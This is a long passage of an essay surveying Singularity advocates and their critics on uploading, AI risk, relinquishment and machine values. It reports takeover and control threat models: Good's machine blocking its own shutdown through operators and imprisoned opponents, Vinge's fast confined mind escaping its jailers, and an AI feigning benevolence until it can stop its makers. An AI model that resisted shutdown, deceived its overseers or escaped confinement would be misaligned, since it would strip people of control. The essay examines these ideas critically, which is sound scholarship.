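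The question about the robots shows that there is no sharp line, but the two ends can still differ, as day and night do. Kurzweil's definition of being human explains why he admires humanity better than it explains what makes someone human. It is too broad, because a machine with no human ancestor could join a civilisation that extends its boundaries and so count as human.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil described the merger mainly as an addition, in which people connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. The brain stays intact, so the worry about being replaced by a copy seems not to arise. But he expected the additions to have millions of times the brain's computing power. If they did a million times as much computing as the brain, the brain would do about 0.0001 per cent of the total, and a person might not notice if it stopped. Kurzweil had raised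 this issue in 2005, when he asked whether people in the 2040s would still link their consciousness to the biological part.

On Moravec's account, uploading would save a person from dying of old age, but he made no promise that the survivor would stay human. In the hostile essay *Uploading*, Filiss quotes his 1993 remark that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human", and takes it as an admission that pattern identity has failed. The remark isn't quite such an admission, because someone could survive as something other than a human. But Moravec didn't expect individuals to last either. In *After Life*, people trade memories and skills until they mostly remember other people's experiences, and their minds break up and recombine into temporary associations. In 1986 he wrote that an immortal can't hope to survive unchanged, and that in the end it makes no difference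 whether machines carry on our heritage by themselves or with copies of us among them.

### Agar's bet

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that a prudent person should refuse to upload even if uploading might well work. His argument resembles Pascal's wager. If Searle is right, uploading kills the person and replaces them with a machine that has no mind. If Searle is wrong, the person gains a faster and longer life. Someone who refuses can still expect a long and healthy biological life, because technology able to upload a brain would probably arrive along with very good medicine. Uploading therefore means risking death to improve on a life that is already good.

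Asking the first people to be uploaded would not settle whether they had survived, since their uploads would report success either way. Kurzweil accepts that no objective test can prove that something is conscious. He predicted that people would come to believe machines that claim to be conscious, but described this as a political and psychological prediction rather than a philosophical argument.

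Whether uploading is a good bet depends on how much someone values the extra years, as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that uploading will kill her. If it works she gets 10,000 years, and if she refuses she gets 1,000. On average uploading gives her 9,000 years, nine times as many. For refusal to be prudent, the extra years must be worth much less to her than the first thousand. Agar had a reason to value them less, because he thought radical enhancement would cut people off from the experiences and relationships they value. Without that reason, his wager argument for refusing fails for anyone who isn't very afraid of risk. It also fails for somebody with a month to live, who gives up very little by trying.

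The philosopher Neil Levy replied that a rule against doing anything that might kill you would forbid far too much, including most car journeys. He also thought uploading was probably less likely to kill people than Agar supposed. In reply, Agar defended his estimate of the risk and his doubts about the rewards. His critics have the stronger argument on the general point, because people reasonably accept small risks of death for much smaller gains than those claimed for uploading. But nobody knows how to estimate the probability that Searle is right, whereas we know roughly how dangerous driving is.

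Kurzweil's gradual merger would also make the bet hard to refuse. Agar's refuser turns down a single operation, but the merger might come as a series of implants, one for deafness and another for memory loss, each with a good medical reason. To refuse, Ana would have to decide in advance how much of her thinking she would leave to machines, and keep to that limit even when the next implant would help her.

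### Whether they despise the body

Charles Rubin, a political scientist, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) that Moravec and Kurzweil share "a deep resentment of the human body". His best evidence is Moravec's statement that he resents having insistent drives that take enormous effort to satisfy and are never completely appeased. Moravec's other writings also support Rubin's claim. In 1986 he called everything about a person except the process going on in their head and body "mere jelly", and in *Pigs in Cyberspace* he imagined people connecting their nerves directly to electronics and discarding their muscles, sense organs and most of the rest as obsolete.

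The charge of contempt for the body fits Kurzweil less well, though his attitude may seem cold. In a dialogue from chapter 7 of *The Singularity Is Near*, another character accuses him of not liking being human, and he replies that he dislikes only the limitations, problems and upkeep of his "version 1.0 body". Elsewhere in the chapter he says that we need a body, and looks forward to changing it at will. He was taking 250 pills a day to look after the body he had until he could rebuild it.

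Even Moravec, who resented the limits of flesh, gave his patient a new body, in a style, colour and material of her choice. He also thought that a transplanted mind would need at least the illusion of a body to stay sane.

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, made a more careful charge in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), that Moravec neglected the body rather than hating it. She argued that he treated identity as information that could move between bodies without loss, and so forgot that human thinking depends on having a particular kind of body. The texts support her charge. Moravec himself wrote that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", because a mind that can move between machines has an identity apart from any of them. He could reply that the simulation would include whatever the body contributes. But the surgeon in his story copies only the brain, and Moravec never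 says how much of the patient's mood and thinking came from her gut, her hormones or her hands.

Rubin also questioned whether an enhanced mind would still be the same person. A person at 45 differs from the same person at 16 partly because their body has changed, and their desires and duties have changed with it. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster and never forgets would differ far more. Rubin compared such a mind to an adult looking at a baby photograph, who knows the baby is them only because other people say so. Moravec largely agreed. In a passage of *Mind Children* that Rubin quotes, he wrote that immortals "must die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors.

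### Whether merger is salvation in technical dress

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci gave the fullest version of this charge in essays and in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Geraci and Robinson summarise it in four parts in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019). Believers divide the world into mind and body, with software and hardware as the modern equivalent. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and expect to enter it by uploading their minds. Geraci traced this structure to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, including the Book of Revelation.

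In a dialogue with Bill Gates in his book, Kurzweil says that "we need a new religion", and that a universe full of intelligence would be about as close to God as he can imagine. Becker quotes the Extropian Max More as saying in 1994 that the need for transcendence seems to be built deeply into humanity, and that people could now see the technology for it coming.

Several advocates reject the comparison with religion. Kurzweil wrote in the same book that being a Singularitarian was a matter of understanding rather than faith. He said he had studied technological trends to time his inventions and hadn't been looking for a replacement for religion. He also quoted More's remark that the world does not need another totalistic dogma. In an afterword to his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that evidence for a singularity had appeared just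 as religious excitement about the year 2000 was growing.

Geraci can accept all of this, because a person can borrow a story without knowing where it came from. But the origin of a forecast doesn't tell us whether it is true, and Kurzweil's forecasts can be checked against events. Becker reports that in 2009 Kurzweil expected technology to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which doesn't seem to have happened. Geraci and Robinson don't use the comparison with religion to dismiss these writers. They say that people who promise immortal minds in machines are doing religious work and competing with other religions.

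The theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld criticised the same promises for being too unlike Christianity. According to Geraci and Robinson, she granted in 2002 that digital technology might offer benefits similar to those that religions promise, but thought its advocates disagreed with most of what Christians hope for. Christians traditionally hope that God will raise the body, whereas Moravec's patient leaves her body behind and relies on a surgeon. The two criticisms are compatible because a story can have the same structure as an older one but promise something different.

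The charge of apocalyptic belief fits Moravec less well than Kurzweil. Moravec's views included dualism, alienation and a new world, as apocalyptic beliefs do, but believers in an apocalypse expect to enjoy paradise as themselves. *Mind Children* describes personal immortality by mind transplant as a technique whose main benefit is to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans".

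## The dangers the advocates described

Most of the best-known Singularity advocates described the danger early, sometimes in more alarming terms than their critics did. Critics often say that advocates ignored the risks, but a better complaint is that many of them described the risks and then recommended going ahead.

### Good's docile machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, used "ultraintelligent machine" to mean the machine that would set off the intelligence explosion. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

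In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat pointed out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition. *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth, for instance, ends the sentence at "ever make", which makes Good sound much more confident than he was. But the condition is not very reassuring, because Good thought people would need the machine to tell them how to control it, and they could trust its advice only if it was already docile.

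Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" (quoted in lukeprog 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected the explosion soon because he thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He wanted the world to end up with a single machine under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. If the Americans and the Russians each built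 one, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit by satellite and decide to merge.

By 1970 Good was less playful. Some people had suggested switching off a dangerous machine, and he described how it might prevent this. It could recommend its own operators, arrange good pay for them, choose older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. He therefore thought people should watch a machine's motivation as they watch a politician's. He also called for an association to discuss the safeguards, and hoped people would have discussed them thoroughly by 1980. The Singularity Institute opened in 2000, and its founders at first wanted to speed AI up.

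According to Barrat, Good eventually changed his mind about human survival. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, Good wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled his opening sentence of 1965 and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

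The only source for this remark is Barrat's transcription. It does not appear in the IEEE Computer Society's published biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, and Good died in 2009, before Barrat's book came out. The remark is probably genuine, since the same document repeats a phrase from the 1965 paper about man building a "deus ex machina in his own image", and Good had worried about rival machines since 1962. But Barrat overstates the change when he calls it a U-turn. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and by 1998 he suspected it was the more likely one.

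### What Vinge meant by the end of the human era

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added his best-known sentence, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He meant that humans would no longer drive progress. He did not treat extinction as certain, since he went on to ask whether people could guide events so that they survived. He also wrote that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

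Vernor Vinge wrote that the posthuman era could be "pretty bad" and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. Another possibility frightened him more. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds about as capable as ours, as components of machines or of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-mindedly devoted to one task that we would put them in a mental hospital. These could be the closest things to humans that remained.

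He thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He expected development to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

That last claim is the weakest. Competition drives governments forward when each expects to gain by winning. If they all believed that the winner would lose control of the machine and die with everyone else, none would want to win, and all would have a selfish reason to agree to stop. Vinge's argument still works if some governments doubt the danger or believe that they alone can manage it. That seems likely enough, but the outcome then depends on what governments believe, which can change.

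Vinge also rejected the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's proposal to build a superintelligence and keep it confined. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the jailers would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of some helpful advice that also allowed an escape. The prisoner in this example is just a faster human, but Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's. He doubted that a thousand years of fast dog-thought would produce one human insight. He also argued that building rules into the machine would not help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the unrestricted machines.

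In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, Vinge (1993) wrote that people could still steer events, like someone who sets off an avalanche and can choose where to start it. He favoured what he called intelligence amplification, which meant making people smarter by connecting them more closely to computers and to one another. He suggested entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, designing software that takes guidance from its users as well as advising them, and treating the internet as a tool that combines human and machine intelligence. He thought amplification would be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, and that it would let people take part. The best outcome he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors and remember where they came from, and that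 those who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly.

Vinge recommended amplifying human intelligence because it would keep people involved, but he was unsure that it would protect them. He had hoped to find a clearly safer route and admitted that he had not. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might even turn out kinder than one descended from predators. He also didn't want AI research to stop or lose funding.

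### Joy and Kurzweil on giving technologies up

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was not a Singularity advocate, but he became alarmed because he took one seriously. He met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read a draft of his next book. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. The essay drew heavily on forecasts by Kurzweil and Moravec, and it worked roughly like this:

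1. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mostly require knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could use them to kill on a huge scale.
2. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered virus or a self-copying robot can multiply. A single accident or attack could therefore spread everywhere.
3. Defences would probably fail or do harm themselves. A shield of tiny machines built to destroy hostile ones might attack living things by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body.
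4. People should therefore give up the most dangerous technologies, and stop pursuing the knowledge that leads to them.

Joy called this relinquishment. He wanted inspections and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. The example shows that a great power can renounce a whole class of weapon, but also that such a ban is hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

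Kurzweil gave his fullest reply to Joy in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He agreed with Joy about the dangers, and Joy's essay quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". But he thought that giving up whole fields would require something like a totalitarian state. It would also deprive sick people of cures and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it while responsible scientists lost the means to build defences. He also argued that nanotechnology isn't a single field that a government could close, because hundreds of separate efforts to make things smaller are leading to it.

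He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which meant giving up narrow, especially dangerous parts of a field. For example, he thought nanotechnologists should agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Any machine that has to copy itself should depend on instructions from a central computer, so that its operators can stop it by cutting off those instructions. He also wanted much more spending on defences, and pointed to computer viruses as a threat that software companies have mostly kept to the level of a nuisance.

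The two men's views were closer than this suggests. In October 2005 they together condemned the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a *New York Times* article, calling the genome a recipe for a weapon. They still disagreed about how much research to give up. Kurzweil's case against broad bans on biotechnology is persuasive, because the same research often produces both the disease and the vaccine.

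Kurzweil's argument for technical safeguards, which he offered in reply to Joy, is much less persuasive for superintelligence, the most powerful technology on Joy's list. He admitted in the same chapter that no absolute protection against strong AI is possible, since a greater intelligence can get around the measures a lesser one designs. By his own account, then, the technical safeguards fail against it. He proposed keeping society open and tolerant, so that machines that grew up within it would share its values.

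### Indifference and competition for resources

Later advocates studied the danger more systematically. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the risks. The Singularity Institute, which had by then turned from hastening superintelligence to making it safe, tried to explain why such a machine would kill people even if nobody had built it to hate them.

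Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence might take the resources humans need to survive. Many kinds of AI would tend to pursue some goal as fully as they could, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials. A superintelligence might therefore take all the solar, chemical and nuclear energy it could reach. If using that energy for something else served its goal better than keeping people alive, people would probably die. They dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction because they saw no reason why an AI would resent its low status, since that kind of resentment evolved in primates. Yudkowsky had made the same point about resources in a 2008 paper, where he wrote that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

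A machine could harm people without any hostility toward them, just as a company that floods a valley to make a reservoir has nothing against the beetles in it. The analogy makes the mechanism easy to accept, but it leaves open how likely such harm is. That depends on whether the machine's goal would have no natural limit, whether the goal would leave out human welfare, and whether the machine would become powerful before anyone could correct it.

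Yudkowsky and colleagues gave reasons for the last of these. They thought software was holding AI back more than hardware, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might already be enough computers to run many fast copies of it. They also warned that a dangerous AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop its makers from destroying it. In that case, years of good behaviour would be little evidence that the AI was safe.

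Their solution was Friendly AI, a machine whose benevolent motives stay the same as it rewrites itself. They illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A friendly machine would refuse to become unfriendly for the same reason. But by the same reasoning, a machine with slightly wrong goals would protect them just as firmly, so its makers would have to get its goals right before it became powerful.

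Giving a machine the right goals would be hard, because human values are complicated and people can't simply list them. Fixed rules might also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them. For example, an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested telling a machine to do what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knew. They offered this as a direction for research and did not claim to know how to build such a machine. They also declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, and said that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

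### Goertzel's and Hanson's dissents

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and a former director of research at the institute, thought this badly overstated. In an October 2010 essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", he described the Scary Idea as the belief that anyone who builds an advanced AI without first proving it friendly will very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody had written the argument down properly, so he reconstructed it himself. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so a rough copy might soon drift into something terrible. An AI with human abilities might improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. Therefore, the result would probably be a disaster unless the AI's makers had proved it safe.

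Goertzel replied that engineers would design an AI for human purposes and teach it among people, much as parents raise a child, rather than pick a mind at random. He also didn't think human values were so fragile, since they have varied widely between cultures and changed over centuries without becoming worthless. He accepted that a very fast takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent human. He wanted researchers to build simpler systems first, study how they behaved and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results. He didn't want them to wait for a proof of safety, which he thought might never come.

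His first reply rebuts the argument as he stated it, but the institute's argument didn't depend on a random mind. It required only a designer to try to give an AI human values and fail, which is easy if those values are complicated. The rest of his case depends on AI improving gradually enough for researchers to learn from early mistakes. The lessons from simple systems may not apply to advanced ones if AI improves suddenly or a young AI hides its intentions.

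In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the institute's director began by listing points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree, including that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel returned to the argument in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), after Bostrom published a book on the subject in 2014. Goertzel took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for restricting it to a small group of government-approved researchers, which would have excluded most of the people he worked with.

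Robin Hanson, the economist who had wanted a testable thesis from Vinge, made a different objection. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a shared blog in 2008, and the institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that one small team's machine overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely. He argued that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans went to the moon, so a few insights about intelligence might make an enormous difference.

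Hanson thought that intelligence consists mostly of many small improvements and accumulated knowledge that no single team could produce. Innovations also spread, because people sell, copy and steal them. He did expect growth to speed up dramatically. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial age, and it might one day double every month. But he expected this to happen across a whole economy of competing firms and machines.

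So far, the development of AI seems to fit Hanson's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. It has taken vast spending on computers and data, and several companies have stayed close together in the lead. But Hanson also expected copies of human brains to arrive before AI built in other ways, which now looks unlikely. None of this settles their dispute, which was about what happens once machines can do AI research without people.

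If Hanson is right that no single machine can seize control, the most important question is whether machines and humans live under the same laws. In his 2009 blog post "Prefer Law to Values", he argued that people should care less about whether robots share their values and more about whether robots respect property and keep contracts. Retired people, after all, live safely among younger and stronger people who could rob them. This is a good argument for a society in which the strong need the law too, but a weaker one if machines become powerful enough to change the law without anyone's agreement.

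### Build it first, steer it, slow it or halt it

Most of these writers thought that rivals would carry on if one party stopped, but they drew different conclusions from this. Good wanted the machine early because he thought people might not survive without its help. Moravec gave a broader version of this reason in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but argued for rushing towards them because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will eventually destroy a culture that stands still, while one that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever. This argument gives a culture a reason to take the risk, but gives much less reason to the people in it, who could reasonably prefer a few hundred years of caution even if a disaster came later.

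In 2010, the Singularity Institute considered Joy's proposal and rejected it, because the benefits of AI and the advantages for whoever had it would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. The institute preferred to solve the problem of friendliness before anyone built a superintelligence. It also hoped for international cooperation to prevent an arms race that the competitor least concerned with safety might win.

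Goertzel came up with the most drastic plan for slowing down. In a 2012 paper, he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people, with worldwide surveillance powers, that would hold back the Singularity until people understood it better. He presented this as an option worth studying. The plan would need a powerful AI that obeyed its instructions and gave up its power on time, so its builders would first have to solve much of the problem it was meant to postpone.

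### Where they stand now

Yudkowsky's position has changed the most. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows what those numbers mean. Such training can produce a system that behaves well but has goals its developers did not intend, much as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and humans invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would take the resources it needed, as in the 2010 argument, and that people could not defeat it. Engineers usually learn from failed prototypes, but they could not learn from the first real failure of a superintelligence because it would kill everyone.

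The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can miss its target, but doesn't show that it must miss by enough to kill everyone. Evolution could not inspect a human brain or plan ahead, whereas engineers can examine a system, test it and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a system too weak to take over may reveal little about one that can. This is the main point in dispute. A halt could be sensible even for someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have only a moderate chance of being right.

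They call for an international treaty that halts the race to superintelligence. Governments would move the most powerful AI chips to places that inspectors can monitor, and the limit for anyone outside the system could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would also ban research that makes AI more powerful and be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, as a last resort. The obstacles to a treaty that the institute described in 2010 still exist, but its former authors now think they won't solve the technical problem in time. Advanced chips also come from a few factories and need huge amounts of power, which makes them easier to find than most of the things Joy wanted to ban.

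Kurzweil remains optimistic. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. He declined to sign because he found the proposal too vague and because those who paused might fall behind those who did not. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he again discussed the dangers at length and concluded that people should press on carefully, since AI could help cure diseases and defend against other threats.

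In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators ("Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...", September 2026).

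## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Between 1996 and 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. If so, nobody needed to choose the machine's values, and anyone who cared about morality should help build it quickly. He has since rejected the argument, and much of his later work on the dangers of AI grew out of finding what was wrong with it.

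### The interim meaning of life

Yudkowsky was in his teens when he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list post of September 1998, he remembered thinking at once that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites* (1996), he announced an online essay containing an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

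Yudkowsky explained his reasoning on the Extropians' list two weeks later. Most goals, he argued, serve other goals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue because his nose itches, and he dislikes itching because evolution made it unpleasant. The chain stops there, without a justification. Yudkowsky thought that a self-justifying goal, if one existed, would be the same for every observer, and he called it the Meaning of Life. A mind that questioned all its goals would make finding this one its goal until it succeeded. He concluded that the Powers, Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and he wrote that they "won't knock us off".

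He had written, though, that the Powers would be ethical if such a goal could override the goals their makers had built in. A few sentences later he repeated the conclusion without that condition. He also wrote that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning then, "ethically speaking", he didn't care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He believed that human lives did have meaning, and said he believed it partly on faith and partly for reasons he hadn't published.

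Yudkowsky gave a more personal explanation in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008). He recalled that his parents told him experience mattered more than intelligence, which convinced him that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. So when somebody objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to construct his own code of ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. But the chimpanzee example shows only that understanding ethics takes some intelligence, and a person can understand cooperation very well, as a good con artist does, without being good.

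### The case in which nothing matters

In December 1998 a list member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked for the chain of logic that led to the Singularity. The answer from Yudkowsky (1998) went roughly like this:

1. Start with no goals at all. Either every goal has zero value, or at least one has some value.
2. If every goal has zero value, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility can be left out of every decision.
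3. People don't know which goal has value, but a superintelligence could find out, and would then do what is right.
4. So creating a superintelligence is worth doing, whatever the valuable goal turns out to be.

An example with invented numbers shows why step 2 seemed powerful. Suppose Maria thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that anything matters. If something does matter, she values a future with a superintelligence at 1,000 and a future without one at 200.

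| Maria's choice | Something matters (1%) | Nothing matters (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Don't build it | 200 | 0 | 2 |

Building is five times as good. If she were certain that something mattered, the figures would be 1,000 and 200, and the ratio would be the same. Her suspicion that life is meaningless, however strong, never changes her decision. The argument doesn't need the zeros. Yudkowsky pointed out ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, that it works just as well if everything is equally meaningful. Putting 100 in both cells of the middle column adds 99 to each total and leaves the gap at 8.

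The arithmetic is correct, but the figures of 1,000 and 200 depend on the assumption that a superintelligence would serve whatever is good. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to serve the good or wreck it, and that a wrecked future is worth minus 1,000. If something matters, building is then worth 0 on average, while not building is still worth 200. With these values, Maria should build only if she thinks the machine has more than a 60 per cent chance of serving the good. Leaving out the case where nothing matters doesn't help her estimate that chance.

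Yudkowsky supported this premise by writing, "I don't see anything else for a superintelligence to do," which is a statement about what he could imagine. He also insisted that nobody had any idea what the valuable goal was. That makes the premise harder to defend, because superintelligence might ruin a wholly unknown good. Pascal's wager has the same problem, because a god might reward honest doubt instead of belief, which is an equally good reason not to believe.

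He also assumed that moral questions have real answers, independent of anyone's opinion. If they don't, he argued, nothing he did could truly be wrong, so he was free to do what he wanted, which was to act as if they do. This argument may defend his own conduct, but it would equally defend a mother who stopped him from building the machine because she wanted her children to live.

On the list, Dan Fabulich challenged the assumption. He quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky admitted that there is "no way to experimentally test the value of any choice" (Fabulich 1998). Yudkowsky took this as a reason to build a mind that could do better. But if people cannot perceive moral value, they also cannot tell whether a machine has discovered it or made a mistake.

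### Atoms, value and forced upgrades

Yudkowsky had already accepted that the right answer might be bad for people. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998), which survives in an unofficial copy, he reduced humanity's fate to three questions. Would superintelligences still need to use resources efficiently, and so have a use for our atoms? Would they consider humans valuable? If so, would they upgrade people by force? He posted the same questions to the mailing list on 8 September 1998.

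| Do they need atoms? | Do they value humans? | Would they force upgrades? | His expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Doesn't arise | "We're dead" |
| Yes | Yes | Efficiency decides | People become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains |
| No | Yes | Yes | People become superintelligences |
| No | Yes | No | People live on in a simulated world until they "grow up" |
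| No | No | Doesn't arise | People probably get all the computing capacity they want, or the superintelligences leave them alone |

He gave no probabilities for these outcomes. He said that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, that the arguments changed every month, and that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. He also withdrew part of what he had told the list in 1996, admitting that he had promised ethical Powers without knowing what "ethical" meant, and that the highest good might require breaking everyone up for their atoms.

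The essay does include an estimate of 85 per cent, but it concerns a machine's goals, not whether humanity would survive. Yudkowsky divided these goals into logical ones, which the machine could justify by reasoning, and arbitrary ones, which its programmers had simply put there. He thought that as the machine redesigned itself, it would keep re-examining its reasons for each goal. An arbitrary goal would not return once it was lost, whereas the machine would rediscover a logical goal each time. He believed the logical goals were almost certain to prevail in any case, and he gave an 85 per cent probability that at some point this outcome would become completely certain, at least for machines that people could design.

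He applied the same reasoning to people. He thought it was wishful thinking for people to expect their future selves to enjoy chocolate, because a liking for chocolate is an arbitrary goal that we inherited from evolution. His evidence was that intelligent people sometimes replace evolved goals with their own. They do, but a couple who use contraception so that they can travel have replaced one human desire with another rather than discovered a goal that every possible mind would share.

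The essay also lists sixteen reasons why people might go on living in a recognisable world after the Singularity. The last is that superintelligences might keep essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps even ones that humans had programmed. Yudkowsky rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned that trying to bring it about was incredibly dangerous. He later spent years trying to work out how to do it safely.

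### "Exactly the wrong answer"

On 2 December 1998 Paul Hughes told the list that he would choose survival over logic. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was just obeying "genetic puppet strings". Hughes then asked whether Yudkowsky would rather see the higher intelligence grow from within people or arrive from outside. Yudkowsky said it made no difference to him: "What matters is that the intelligence exist." Once it did, he said, he would have handed over the responsibility.

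In the same post, he argued that a rapid Singularity was also best for humanity, because technology would soon allow one person to destroy the world and delay would only add to the danger. Read with that argument, the earlier sentence is less indifferent to whether anyone survives than it sounds alone. He wrote that the only choice left was to open the box and find out whether people lived, "or die rather than look". He worked for the Singularity because he thought it gave people their best chance, and he accepted in advance whatever it did to them.

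Four days later, Yudkowsky (1998) went further than acceptance and called Bostrom's proposal to build strong moral drives into the machines, with a high value on human survival, "exactly the wrong answer". Bostrom had proposed this because he was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral. He wrote that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that recognising what is good is different from being motivated to do it.

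He considered what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong. If they told the machine to preserve human life but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive and screaming for trillions of years, forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He would rather die quickly. He thought the programmers should tell the machine to look for correct answers and leave the values to it. He gave built-in values a 1 per cent chance of producing a paradise where the alternative was extermination.

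Bostrom also thought people would want to make sure the machines were kind to them and let them upload, whether or not that was the moral course. Yudkowsky, who already accepted that people might die, answered that guaranteeing such treatment would be immoral, as bad as torturing children to death and more certainly evil.

Yudkowsky's example of the screaming immortals is a good argument that writing values into a machine is hard and that a small mistake could be terrible. It doesn't show that a machine would be safe if nobody wrote any in. When Yudkowsky changed his mind, he still believed that the task was hard and that mistakes could be terrible. He ended up much closer to Bostrom, who wanted people to choose the values, but he worried more than Bostrom had about getting them wrong.

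### Survival in the plans of 1999 and 2000

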